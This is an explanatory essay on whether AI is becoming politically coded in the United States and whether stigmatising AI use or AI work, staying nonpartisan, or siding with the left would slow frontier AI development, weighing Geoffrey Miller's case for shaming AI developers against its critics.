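# The political coding of AI, and whether making AI socially undesirable slows its development

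## What it means for AI to be politically coded

A thing is politically coded when people associate it with one political side, so that a person's view of it signals which side they are on. Americans have coded cars, light bulbs and face masks this way, and they now argue about whether artificial intelligence (AI) is next. The argument matters most to people who want to slow AI development, because they disagree about how to do it. Some want to make using or building AI shameful. Others fear that such a campaign would make opposing AI one party's cause and push the other party into defending the industry. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, which has two dominant parties and most of the leading AI companies, and it may not apply to countries with other party systems.

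### The terms

Hybrids and large pickup trucks are politically coded, in that many Americans use them to guess how the driver votes. Two habits contribute to this coding: following party cues and reacting against the other party. A *party cue* is a signal of where a party or its leaders stand, which voters use to form their own view. Someone who knows nothing about a school-bond measure, for example, might check her party's leaflet and vote accordingly. *Out-party reaction* means moving away from a position because the other party holds it. A man who has never thought about his gas stove might start to defend it after politicians he dislikes propose restricting it. Because party cues depend on trust and out-party reaction depends on dislike, a statement by Democratic leaders could repel Republicans without moving Democrats.

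The *partisan gap* is the difference, in percentage points, between Democrats and Republicans on one survey question. If 60% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans oppose a new stadium, the gap is 15 points. A gap can exist without coding, because the two parties' voters differ in age, schooling and work. The blogger Sean Goedecke lists reasons why opposition to AI has become left-wing. One is that the left holds more than its share of the computer jobs that AI threatens. That would create a gap even if no politician had ever mentioned AI. He also says that Donald Trump primes his opponents against AI by supporting it and posting AI-made images, which is an example of coding.

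*Salience* is how much attention an issue gets from voters and politicians, whatever they think of it. For example, many people dislike changing the clocks twice a year, but very few choose a senator because of it. The salience of AI seems to have risen during 2026. In May, the political scientist Kyle Saunders noted in *AIPolitics 18* that voters ranked AI well below inflation, immigration and health care. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that in November over half of midterm voters considered data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, a major factor in their vote, though not the most important one. Ranking AI against other issues is different from calling data centres a major factor, so the comparison can at most suggest that salience rose, not by how much.

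*Stigma* is social disapproval that lowers a person's standing. A smoker who hides her cigarettes from new colleagues is trying to avoid it. People can attach stigma to using AI or building it.

### Which side AI belongs to

Americans have not settled whether AI belongs to the left or the right. Krugman's *The Road to MechaHitler* quotes a speech at a Bitcoin event in which Vice President JD Vance described a view that cryptocurrency is a right-leaning technology and AI a left-leaning or even communist one, though he thought this was overstated in both directions. By August 2026, his own administration was signalling the opposite. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that after Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, signed a moratorium by executive order, a White House official said Democrats wanted to stifle innovation and weaken the country against China. A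 Republican voter who reads that learns that his party supports AI and Democrats oppose it. But Axios also found activists with ties to the Tea Party, a conservative movement, protesting against data centres and telling Republicans to stop ignoring the issue.

Saunders sorts the political elite into four factions: Democrats hostile to AI (Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the party), Democrats in favour of it (the investor Reid Hoffman), Republicans hostile to it (Senator Josh Hawley and the broadcaster Steve Bannon) and Republicans in favour (Vance and the investor Marc Andreessen). He limits the map to politicians, donors and policy experts. Political scientists have two accounts of how ordinary voters come to divide. In *Issue Evolution* (1989), Carmines and Stimson argued that party leaders took opposing positions on race after 1964 and voters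 followed them. Saunders and Alan Abramowitz gave voters a larger role, arguing that once leaders had made their differences clear, people with consistent views moved to the party that matched them.

If voters take their views on AI from party leaders, its political coding depends on who runs each party and could flip with a new nominee in 2028. If they instead form those views from what they already think about technology, jobs and regulation, keeping party leaders neutral would only postpone the division. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study that found North Americans' beliefs about AI's economic effects tended to line up with existing political divides. Either process would produce that pattern, so the finding doesn't show which one is at work.

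Whether AI seems left-wing or right-wing also depends on which part of AI people have in mind. *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, 2026) describes a *Newsweek* scorecard on which Republicans and Democrats in Congress scored similarly in several areas of AI policy but far apart on data centres, where Republicans averaged "Lean Booster" and Democrats "Lean Skeptic". *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes "regulate tech companies" as a left-wing phrase and "beat China" as a right-wing one, and suggests that AI safety, the effort to prevent catastrophic harm from AI, is starting to look left-wing.

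### Disliking AI, not using it, and slowing it down

"Opposition to AI" can mean a feeling, a habit or an effect on the industry, and each can easily occur without the others. A teacher can dislike chatbots and still plan lessons with one because her school pays for it. A retired engineer can avoid them because he thinks they do not work, without being hostile to them. A programmer can use AI all day, enjoy it, and still want a *pause*, meaning a halt or enforced slowdown of *frontier development* (the training of the most capable new systems) by law, treaty or agreement among companies.

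Two readers replying to *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* disagree about the left's view of AI. One says the left decided years ago not to use AI or help build it, and to suppress it through regulation. The other says people on the left abstain because they think AI is a scam. Low use among left-wing voters would fit both accounts, but a person who thinks AI is a scam has little reason to fear the next model or campaign for a treaty against it.

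Opposition to data centres may reflect local concerns rather than hostility to AI. The voters CBS News surveyed opposed a data centre in their own community, and some might accept the same building elsewhere. Mollman lists electricity, water, utility bills and incentives for developers among the campaign's grievances. Showing that hostility slows frontier development would require evidence about training runs, spending or computing capacity, which an opinion poll cannot supply.

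### From attitude to money

Public attitudes could affect the pace of AI development in two ways. One is commercial, in which people who dislike AI use it less, so companies earn less, attract less investment, and train fewer or smaller frontier systems.

Any of these steps could fail. People may keep using AI they say they dislike, or use it without telling anyone, and at work the employer often decides whether they use it. If use does fall, the lost revenue depends on who leaves. When a customer on a free plan leaves, the company loses no subscription revenue and may save some computing costs. Investors pay for earnings they expect years from now, and a bad year with consumers need not change that expectation. A company short of money can protect its training budget by cutting other spending, or it may lose ground to a rival that the stigma doesn't affect, perhaps in another country.

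Hostility to AI can reduce consumer use much more than it reduces a company's training budget. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that hostility cuts consumer use by 20%, consumers supply a third of a company's revenue, and revenue pays for half of its training budget, with investors paying for the rest. The budget then falls by 0.20 × 1/3 × 1/2, or about 3%. If hostility also leads investors to withdraw a fifth of their funding, the budget loses another 10%, about three times the loss from consumers.

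### From attitude to law

Public attitudes to AI can affect its development through legislation, by changing how people vote and then what laws are passed. The weakest point in this process used to be the issue's low salience, since legislators have no reason to act if voters who dislike AI choose candidates based on the price of groceries. Even now, dislike of AI doesn't always change how people vote. Most Republicans surveyed by CBS News opposed a data centre in their area, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Ballot measures avoid this problem because voters decide on the rule itself. Mollman counts 41 measures on data centres across ten states in November 2026, with voters backing some restriction or ban in all but one.

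Greater public attention can give dislike of AI some force, but it can also draw AI into ordinary partisan conflict. When few people pay attention, a small group with access to the president can steer policy. In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht argues that the "tech right", the technology investors and executives allied with Trump, has done this and will lose influence as mainstream politicians take over the issue. But he says those politicians also bring vocal opposition to every small proposal.

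Votes may then fail to become law. Trump remains president, and Singh reports in *Why Democrats' win in US midterms could spell trouble* that he backs the expansion of data centres. Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. The federal government could also override or block state laws on AI, which is known as *preemption*. Coalitions also find it easier to block a measure than to agree on one. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes the alliance against a federal moratorium on state AI laws as almost impossibly broad, but adds that its members agree less on what a law should contain.

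A law that does pass may not slow frontier development. Singh reports that after the midterms, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in AI development, while Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres. Under Sanders's proposal, companies could keep training in their existing data centres, and any shortage of computing capacity would come later. CNA's *AI, data-center stocks slump as Democratic sweep clouds expansion plans* cites an estimate by UBS analysts that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the capacity the United States expects to add in 2028. That is a large share of the additions but a smaller share of total capacity. The same computers also serve everyday customers, so a company with too few of them could limit customers' use and keep training.

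The chains can also cross, because votes can affect investors without any fall in use or any new law. KJZZ's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) reports that fear of a crackdown helped to drive the technology-heavy Nasdaq index down by more than 5% two days after the midterms, before the new Congress had met. The effect on training is less clear. Investors already doubted that the industry's spending would pay off, and the index regained a little the next day. Share prices are also a poor gauge of how much AI a company will build. CNA reports that on the day before the rout, shares in the biggest cloud companies had held up because investors bet that slower construction would rein in their spending.

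### Shaming people and making restraint attractive

Stigma of use falls on anyone who might open a chatbot and acts at the start of the commercial chain, while stigma of work falls on the far fewer people who build or finance frontier systems and can affect training directly. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2023) wrote about stigma of work in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*. He argued that forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, depend on how hard the technical problem is and how much talent, money and equipment go into it. He thought forecasters were wrong to assume that those resources would keep growing, since moral disgust could drive researchers and investors away. A campaign can promote one kind of stigma without the other, because someone can consistently think an office worker blameless for summarising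 her email with AI and an engineer culpable for training the next model.

Shame is also only one way to change behaviour. Campaigners against drunk driving condemned drunk drivers, but they also gave designated drivers a respected role. AI campaigners could similarly give company leaders credit for slowing down. They could also use *moral reframing*, which means arguing for a policy from the audience's own values. For example, they might present a pause as a way to protect wages when speaking to a trade unionist, and family life when speaking to a religious conservative. Shame depends more than these approaches on who delivers it, since people seldom feel disgraced when someone they already dislike disapproves of them.

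### Timeline

- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.
- **November 2024:** Trump wins the presidential election. In January 2025 he revokes President Biden's executive order on AI safety.
- **2025:** The Senate strikes a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill in July, and in December Trump signs an executive order against such laws.
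- **2026:** Staff and leaders of AI companies call for a slower pace. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman, his counterpart at OpenAI, agrees with its central call.
- **November 2026:** Democrats win the midterm elections, and voters in ten states decide on local data-centre measures.

### Four strategies and five questions

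Advocates of stigma want using AI or working on it to damage people's reputations, and by 2023 Miller was inclined to recommend this. Advocates of staying out of party politics want regulation and treaties with champions in both parties. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* also proposes expressing no public opinions on unrelated causes. Others would take a side, including Bracy, who in *The Critics are Right* wants progressives to define the politics of AI themselves. Supporters of a popular pause movement hope to build a coalition broad enough to turn public anxiety into political action, in the spirit of Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

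The choice among them depends on five questions of fact:

- Do Americans' views of AI follow their party?
- Does opposition to AI on one side make the other side speed it up?
- Does shame reduce the use of AI, or does it teach people to hide it?
- Does an appealing message get people to act, or only to agree?
- Does public hostility slow the building of frontier systems?

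## The case for making AI use and AI work shameful

Miller's 2023 essay, the fullest case that shame could slow AI, began as a forecast. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy was running a contest on the probability that someone would develop AGI by January 2043. Miller instead asked how likely a public backlash was to delay AGI, and thought it fairly likely. He took no position in the essay on whether a backlash would be good, though he already leaned towards recommending one, and by 2025 he was doing so.

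### What would set off a backlash

Miller thinks two centuries of fiction, from *Frankenstein* to *The Terminator*, have taught people to fear artificial minds, so campaigners would need only something real to trigger that fear. His first candidate is unemployment. He expected AI to displace lawyers, accountants, journalists and other professionals before manual workers. These professionals are educated, politically active and quick to take up moral causes on social media. Once out of work, they would have time to organise, and some would have savings to live on. He put this five to twenty years away.

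The second trigger is sex. Miller predicted deepfake pornography, sex robots and erotic chatbots with the voices of real neighbours or former partners. He expected these to offend both Christian conservatives and feminists, and thought the public might come to see AI researchers as traders in digital slaves. The third is violence. Terrorists or stalkers could kill from a distance with drones or hacked cars, and Miller expected people to blame AI even if the companies disowned the killers.

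Sex looks like the weakest of these triggers. As one commenter pointed out, the same reasoning would have predicted bans on the internet and video games, yet disgust at some of their content never turned most people against the technologies. Unemployment is different because it harms the people who would protest. But another commenter feared that most people would not realise AI threatened their jobs until shortly before it could do them, when it would be too late for a strike to be effective.

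### The four resources

Miller argues that stigma would deprive AI developers of talent, funding, suppliers and legal freedom. To show how it would drive away talent, he imagines a public that sees AI researchers as evil, so that parents disown them, spouses divorce them and landlords refuse to rent to them. Researchers could escape this by moving to cybersecurity, video games or cryptocurrency, which also pay well.

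Miller thinks AI researchers would be especially easy to shame because they are used to status, money and admiration. He contrasts them with people who study the genetics of behaviour or differences in intelligence. Those researchers have faced hostility for decades, and the ones who remain are stubborn enough to bear it. But the same selection would take place in AI, because the people who care most about others' disapproval would leave first and companies would keep those who care least. Miller also told a commenter that stigma had greatly slowed these older fields by cutting off government grants and access to leading journals. The leading AI companies do not need government grants or access to those journals.

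Miller expects investors to treat AI as many already treat tobacco, gambling and weapons. Some use environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria to exclude companies they consider unethical, and he thinks they could easily add AI. He also expects moral disgust to spread to associated companies. If OpenAI became disreputable, he argues, people would sell shares in its partner Microsoft, other investors would sell in anticipation, and Microsoft would have to cut its ties to OpenAI or see its share price collapse. Miller admits that some investors would buy the cheap shares, but warns that they could lose heavily if the stigma lasted. His own examples weaken this argument, since tobacco, gambling and weapons companies still find plenty of investors.

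Suppliers would come under the same pressure. Miller lists chip sellers, cloud providers, banks, lawyers, recruiters and caterers. An AI company can replace its caterer in a week. Chip makers are much harder to replace, but they earn a great deal from AI and so have strong reasons to put up with disapproval.

The last resource is legal freedom. Legislators could ban AGI development, and Miller thinks prosecutors could use existing laws, such as those against reckless endangerment, if enough people believed AGI put their lives at risk.

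Miller claims that public hostility could slow AI more than even the most draconian global regulation. He argues that developers still have every motive to evade a law, whereas stigma deprives them of colleagues and money and makes their neighbours willing to report them. The comparison is a little unfair to regulation, because Miller counts new laws among the effects of stigma. He also lists political polarisation among the things that could strongly delay AI research, but does not consider how the opposing party might react to it.

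### Why Miller thinks shame has to come before bans

Miller holds that governments struggle to ban things the public does not already condemn. He writes that countries found it fairly easy to agree to ban chemical weapons after gas attacks in the First World War horrified people. Human cloning acquired a stigma in the 1990s, and bans followed. By contrast, Americans' disapproval of cannabis began to fade in the 1960s, and many states later legalised it.

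Miller gives two reasons for this pattern. First, politicians from opposing parties find it hard to agree on a restriction unless the public already dislikes its target. Second, police officers and soldiers would not use force against AI developers unless they thought the law was morally right, as he argued in *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working* (2025), a contribution to a LessWrong discussion.

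The examples show that disapproval came before the bans, but not that it caused them. The injuries from poison gas could have produced both the disgust and the treaties. The taboo on chemical weapons is also mainly a taboo on using them, and it did not require anyone to shun chemists. One commenter on Miller's plea observed that campaigns against nuclear weapons, tobacco and fossil fuels targeted companies, executives and politicians and largely left researchers alone, so nobody has really tested what Miller proposes.

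The same commenter countered that governments have restricted cruelty to animals, while shaming factory-farm workers has never succeeded, and that minimum-wage laws have raised pay where appeals to employers' consciences failed. Miller replied that the movements against slavery, vivisection and landmines all stigmatised what they opposed, and the commenter moved from opposition to uncertainty. These movements support the idea that public disapproval of a practice helps a ban to pass and to last, but they give less support to ostracising every individual involved.

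### Whom to shame

By September 2025, Miller was calling for "a global campaign to stigmatize and ostracize anyone trying to build ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human. He made the call in a speech to a gathering of the American nationalist right in Washington, which he published as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (Miller, 2025). He also wanted to target the industry's investors, lobbyists and online defenders, as well as safety researchers at AI companies, whose work he regards as public relations. He wanted critics to shame all these people and later offer them a way back if they left the industry, told the public what they had seen and joined the fight against ASI.

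Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued for a narrower stigma in an exchange with Miller in the comments on the talk. He favours stigma for people who do frontier development, alongside regulation and financial pressure, but opposes stigmatising everyone "associated with" AI, which includes engineers who build self-driving cars and people trying to stop AGI. His main concern is that the public understand which risks are real, so that social pressure falls on the people who create them.

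Miller replied that he largely agreed and had no objection to AI built for a single purpose. He had already told the conference that he advises a company that makes AI matchmaking software. Their agreement does not cover the hard case of safety researchers at frontier companies. Miller counts them among the culprits. Under Habryka's test, they are fair targets if they are responsible for building the system, which depends on whether their work mainly makes it safer or mainly helps the company release it sooner.

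Others in the discussion of Miller's plea accepted harsh judgements of AI work but objected to condemning the people who do it. One thought it right to call a company's goal evil, but not a young researcher, because the insult would make it harder for her to change her mind gradually. Miller replied that AI companies and their critics had talked politely for a decade while development only sped up, and that salaries had grown large enough for people to ignore their consciences.

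Boaz Barak, one of the intended targets, also responded. He works at OpenAI on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), and he doubted that the tactic would work. He objected especially to a comparison with Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, and said it did not make him want to engage with the people who drew it. One man's reaction cannot show how thousands of researchers would respond, and anyone facing ostracism has an interest in calling it useless. Still, Barak takes the risks of AI seriously and reads his critics, so if shame does not move him, it will probably have less effect on colleagues who do neither.

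Barak compared the tactic to the confrontational veganism of the campaign group PETA, which he considers ineffective. Another participant had already pointed out that most people eat meat, so a campaigner who calls it murder is accusing her own audience, whereas very few people build frontier AI and everyone else can condemn them without giving anything up. Campaigners lose that advantage if they also shame everyone who uses a chatbot.

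The strategy also risks driving away one side of politics. *Excerpts on AI* (2025), a LessWrong post, quotes a report in *The Verge* in which Miller tells an executive at the conference that the AI industry is full of "globalist, secular, liberal, feminized transhumanists". Kaj Sotala replied on LessWrong that liberals who heard this might decide to support AI. Miller answered that he wanted to avoid coding AI safety as left or right and was only using moral reframing, appealing to conservatives with the dignity of work and to liberals with economic inequality. Tailoring the message to each group is harder when journalists report what he tells the other.

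### Shaming people who use AI

When a commenter proposed boycotting the companies that fund AGI, Miller answered that hundreds of millions of people would not give up Gmail or Windows, and that people who know AI developers personally had the most leverage. The commenter thought a boycott had more leverage, because far more people use the companies' products than know a developer, and developers can always find friends who share their enthusiasm.

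Many of AI's cultural critics focus on its use. Some refuse to use AI on principle, as the linguist Emily Bender does with chatbots. One person's refusal doesn't shame anyone, but refusal can create stigma once a group expects it of its members and thinks less of those who use AI.

In *Why shaming people about AI slop isn't enough to stop Big AI*, the technologist and writer Anil Dash (2026) describes stigma as the usual tactic of critics who lack the industry's money. They stigmatize both the use of AI and its output, which they call slop. Dash thinks the tactic has been pretty effective among people who make or care about creative work. Many of them dislike the look of AI images or feel betrayed when they learn that a machine made something they enjoyed, and fan communities enforce the consensus strictly. Programmers are the main exception, though even they object to slop in the parts of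 software that users see.

But Dash does not believe that shame can stop the big AI companies. He argues that they have "priced in" their customers' embarrassment because they have seen other technology companies survive it. Some people are half-ashamed to be on Facebook, he writes, but they stay on it. The #DeleteUber campaign, early in Trump's first term, briefly frightened Uber's leaders, but they adapted and most people forgot why they had been angry. In his view, shaming people about AI rarely stops them from using it and mostly makes them quieter about it, which does not reduce what the companies earn from their subscriptions.

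Dash offers these cases as analogies and gives no figures on AI use, so experiments are needed to test the claim about hiding. Someone who leaves Facebook loses touch with friends who stay, but a person can give up a chatbot alone, which suggests that shame might work better on AI than it did on Facebook. Uber is a closer match to AI because a passenger could switch to another app or a taxi. The campaign against Uber worried the company's leaders, which is some evidence that a short, concentrated burst of anger can affect a company in ways that lasting embarrassment cannot.

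Dash would rather offer people something better. His model is a campaign video by Zohran Mamdani, the New York politician, who visited a part of the Bronx that had swung towards Trump, listened to voters without scolding them, and asked whether frozen rents and free buses would improve their lives. Critics of AI could likewise point people to user-owned tools that respect privacy and the environment. Dash suspects that they prefer mockery because it is easier and wins praise from their friends. But his aim differs from Miller's. If everyone moved to community-owned AI, the large companies would lose customers, but people would use as much AI as before.

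### How much stigma it would take

Several people who replied to Miller's 2023 essay doubted that ordinary disapproval would be enough. One argued that the stigma would have to be nearly universal and as strong as the one against incest, so that researchers could hardly find anyone willing to discuss the subject. Cryptocurrency and the gene-editing tool CRISPR both provoked outrage, but large communities carried on with them. Pornography has carried a mild stigma for decades and is still a booming industry.

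Miller replied that pornography is cheap to make, since a few people with a camera can produce it, whereas advanced AI needs large investments, skilled teams and access to cloud computing, so stigma can disrupt it at more points. This argument is convincing about money and equipment but less so about talent, because a company can function as long as enough capable people remain. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20,000 people could do frontier research and the companies need 2,000 of them. A stigma that drove away 80% would still leave 4,000 candidates. The companies would have to pay more and would lose some of their best people, which might delay them but not stop them. Halting AI development would therefore require near-universal stigma, but Miller's forecast required only that development slow down.

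People do not seem close to condemning AI universally. Research from the psychologist Michael Inzlicht's laboratory found that only a minority of people moralise AI, or treat it as a matter of right and wrong, and *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (Oldemburgo de Mello, 2026) follows up that work. In the discussion of his plea, Miller maintained that most people already worry about AI and only need to learn that others agree. A commenter there cited a survey in which 55% of Americans thought that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and 12% disagreed. But people can want a danger reduced without wanting to shun anyone, as most do with car accidents. The commenter also warned that if a movement calls people evil before most of the public agrees, onlookers may side with the accused. He added that the public looks to leading AI scientists and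 even company heads to judge whether the danger is real. Miller cites warnings from Altman and Amodei as evidence, so he is asking the public both to believe them and to ostracise them.

Other critics thought the benefits of AI were too large for stigma to overcome. A company that makes its software better at processing text can profit from it in almost any business, and it can do the research in private more easily than a laboratory can clone a human being. Miller called the benefits of AGI speculative and added that a stigmatised technology loses its reputation for being useful. That may be true of benefits that companies have only promised, but stigma is much less likely to change the mind of someone whose chatbot already saves her an hour a day, and whose payments help to fund the next model.

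The anger might also be directed at the wrong systems. Every trigger in Miller's essay involves what he calls narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks, but he fears general AI most. One commenter predicted that outrage over misused narrow AI would not lead to the well-aimed and globally coordinated measures needed to slow AGI. The seriousness of this problem depends on the trigger. If an accountant loses her job to a general-purpose chatbot, she will be angry at a company that may also be training frontier systems. If a stranger makes a deepfake of her with a cheap app, she may campaign for a law against deepfakes, which would not stop frontier training. Another commenter suggested publicising the companies' own ambitions, such as OpenAI's stated goal of building systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Miller strongly agreed. Such a campaign would direct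 anger at frontier development itself, without waiting for a scandal.

Too much anger could also lead to violence, which Miller rejects and thinks almost always damages a cause. He told the same commenter that the movement would need "just the right amount" of stigma, enough to pause AI for a few decades without getting researchers or executives hurt. The commenter doubted that anyone could calibrate it that precisely. Miller's proposal makes this especially hard because he wants millions of people to treat a small group as traitors to their species, and no organiser could control how each of them acted.

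## The dispute over staying out of party politics or taking a side

Miller wants conservatives and liberals alike to condemn AI developers, which would be easier if the issue did not become associated with one party. Other people who fear advanced AI disagree about whether it can or should stay nonpartisan. Some would avoid every unrelated political argument, and some would keep AI itself out of the headlines. Others have given up on neutrality and want to join the left or win over the right.

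### Sticking to one cause

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that leading figures in AI safety undermine their warnings when they post about housing, foreign wars and campus culture. The essay opens with an imaginary astronomer who has found an asteroid with an even chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress and founds an institute to deflect it, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform. Even if she is right about zoning, people will wonder how real the asteroid can be if she has attention left for anything else, and they will start to see it as one more political cause.

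The essay does not recommend avoiding politics altogether, which would be impossible for people who want governments to regulate computing power and sign treaties with rivals. It distinguishes "load-bearing" politics, the policies the movement exists to win, from "hobby politics", which is everything else. Each hobby opinion makes the whole movement less credible to people who don't already agree. For example, a researcher's post about immigration could put off a senator whom a colleague has spent months trying to persuade.

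The essayist argues that the universal wish not to die may not keep the cause from becoming partisan, because climate campaigners also had a universal message and climate policy became partisan anyway. Carbon taxes and drilling restrictions threatened certain industries, which spent decades and billions presenting climate policy as a left-wing cause. The proposed solutions also resembled things the left already wanted, such as regulation and international coordination. Activists then took up so many other causes that sceptical Republicans saw climate policy as part of a package they disliked.

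To avoid the same outcome, the essay proposes three rules:

- Safety organisations should endorse no candidates, except perhaps over AI safety, and should hold no institutional opinions on other subjects.
- The more public a person's role in AI safety, the more she should keep her other causes to herself.
- The movement should deliberately cultivate champions on both the left and the right.

The climate story only partly supports these rules. Activists had little control over two of its three causes, the industries' spending and the left-wing character of the solutions. Discipline would have given the industries less to quote, but they might have succeeded anyway. AI safety also has no formal membership, so nobody can make its leading figures follow the rules, and opponents need only a few indiscreet ones to quote. The essayist accepts that bipartisanship is unstable and will take continuous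 effort to maintain.

One reader tested the argument on Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, who posts about climate change almost every day but also about Palestine, child development and disputes over terminology. The reader never doubted that Stallman cares about the climate. The essayist replied that Stallman's manner had repeatedly damaged his causes, and pointed to his resignation as president of the Free Software Foundation. The reader is also a poor test because he already follows Stallman closely, and the essay is about people who are not yet persuaded. Another objection is that many people in AI safety trace both AI risk and other social problems to the same failures of coordination, so for them a view on another issue may not be a separate interest.

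Some advocates of neutrality want to go beyond staying out of party politics and actively keep the public from identifying AI safety with any one group. They suggest expert statements signed by people from both parties, annual briefings for politicians from both, and early access to new research for journalists of different political leanings. People already associate AI ethics, a field concerned with harms such as biased algorithms, with the left, so these advocates want AI safety groups to stay on friendly terms with the field without merging with it.

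These advocates also want both parties to work from the same facts. American pilots can report mistakes confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and a similar database for AI companies would give experts shared evidence about what has gone wrong. Clear and immediate evidence of damage helped keep the ozone layer out of party politics. But the worst harms that AI safety advocates fear have not happened yet, so a database of past incidents can provide only indirect evidence of them.

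### Keeping AI out of the headlines

All these proposals assume that advocates' behaviour affects whether AI becomes partisan. Others think that almost any issue in the United States becomes partisan once enough voters care about it, because there are only two parties and candidates have to win over their own side in primaries before the general election. On this view, AI will be partisan by 2028 if its capabilities keep growing, and safety advocates can only delay this, however carefully they behave.

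The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described how a small circle of officials, committees and interest groups handles an issue in technical terms for long periods, changing policy gradually, until a crisis or a social movement draws general attention. The parties then begin to fight, and policy can change suddenly. American gun control was mainly a question of crime prevention until the National Rifle Association turned from hunting and marksmanship to the right to bear arms after its 1977 convention. States have since passed more extreme laws in both directions. Yet both parties still widely support some restrictions, such as keeping guns from people under domestic-violence restraining orders, so an issue can become partisan without ending all agreement.

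Leicht's *Seductive Salience* proposes delay as a strategy. He worries less about partisanship than about imprecision. Once AI's effect on jobs becomes salient, he expects voters to blame AI for unemployment from any cause, and politicians to attach it to whatever they were already campaigning about. Sanders, who has long fought corporations, becomes an advocate of a pause, and Hawley, who dislikes big technology companies, becomes a critic of AI laboratories. Support for regulation would then depend more on how voters feel about the economy than on how dangerous AI systems are.

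Leicht would accept public attention to large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs, because it could never pass without public pressure, and he would prepare good policies in advance. He would rather avoid such attention for frontier safety rules and international treaties, because he thinks a slightly wrong version could do more harm than good. He fears, for example, that heavy-handed rules would lead companies to use their best systems mainly inside their own laboratories, where democratic governments would have less influence over them.

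He also thinks public anger is more useful for stopping a policy than for designing one. His example is the broad alliance against a federal moratorium on state AI laws, which included Nashville artists and fans of Bannon's *War Room* programme.

Leicht believes industry and safety groups could use their campaign money to persuade politicians to talk about something other than AI, since politicians often raise an issue before voters ask about it. The two sides would meanwhile negotiate through "secret Congress", a term some use for bills that pass with support from both parties because few voters notice them. Safety advocates could still threaten to stir up public demand for something much worse if the companies refused a reasonable compromise.

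Leicht admits that delaying the public's say raises a democratic objection, which troubles him. He answers that elected representatives are entitled to try to solve a problem during their terms and then let voters judge the results. But his strategy works best when voters don't notice what their representatives have done, and then they can't judge it. Quiet politics also favours whoever already has access to power, and Leicht says elsewhere that the tech right had plenty of access.

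The strategy may also have come too late, at least for data centres. ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, a 2026 interview with Leicht, opens by observing that AI's salience already felt very different from six months earlier. By November, data centres were on the ballot, and restrictions won in nearly every state that voted, even though the parties in Congress had moved apart on the subject. That result fits poorly with the theory that salience makes an issue partisan.

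More technical legislation may still pass quietly. The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* describes a bill from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Trahan presented it as a small step that everyone should be able to support. Leading the Future, a political committee funded by the AI industry, has not endorsed the bill but said the two representatives deserved credit for their bipartisanship. Obernolte said OpenAI's head of global affairs asked how he could help.

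This looks like the compromise Leicht hopes for, but it could also mean that the bill requires little of the companies. Leading the Future spent millions to defeat Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had championed AI regulation in New York's legislature. The committee therefore praises supporters of modest regulation while campaigning against someone more ambitious. This helps compromise, but it improves safety only if the modest bill does enough.

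### Joining the left

Some people who fear AI think avoiding the left was the original mistake. A reader of *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argued that many people concerned about safety lacked a left-wing "immune system" against commercial motives, so they joined for-profit laboratories to work on alignment. Those laboratories went on to race each other and work with the US government. The reader believes that if these people had belonged to the left, they would have distrusted the laboratories and opposed AI from outside.

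The essayist replied that most people at AI companies are fairly apolitical and just like working on interesting technology. Miller complains that the industry is full of liberals. If he is right, liberal views do not stop people from building AI. The reader was thinking of a more anti-corporate left, whose members might well refuse such jobs, but companies could then hire someone else. Refusal would probably have mattered most when the field was small and skilled researchers were harder to replace.

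The reader also expects AI to create extreme inequality of power before it kills anyone, perhaps by making a dictatorship possible. Many safety proposals would restrict advanced AI to a few governments and companies, which on this view would make that inequality worse. A movement with more of the left's suspicion of power might notice the problem sooner. This is a stronger reason to listen to the left than the argument about jobs, because it concerns what safety advocates should ask for and does not depend on guesses about who would have worked where.

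The likely drawback of siding with the left is that left-wing allies would ask AI safety groups to support their other causes. Sanders's speech in September 2026 at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, suggests how this might look. He and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, were about to introduce a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. The New Republic reports that Sanders also used the speech to promote a fund that would distribute AI companies' wealth and give the public a role in managing them. A conservative who shared his fear of superintelligence would have heard about the ban and the fund together.

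Leicht doubts that recruiting Sanders has achieved much. In his view, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would have turned against AI anyway, because opposing it fits their case against corporations. Safety advocates helped introduce them to the subject and influenced their language, but Leicht calls the resulting proposal "an ineffective version of an ill-advised idea", with almost no chance of passing. He would have preferred advocates to give them well-tested policies on workers and redistribution before they took up the issue themselves. He concedes that people who think disaster is very likely may accept a poor proposal if it offers any chance of changing course.

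### Whether the left takes AI seriously

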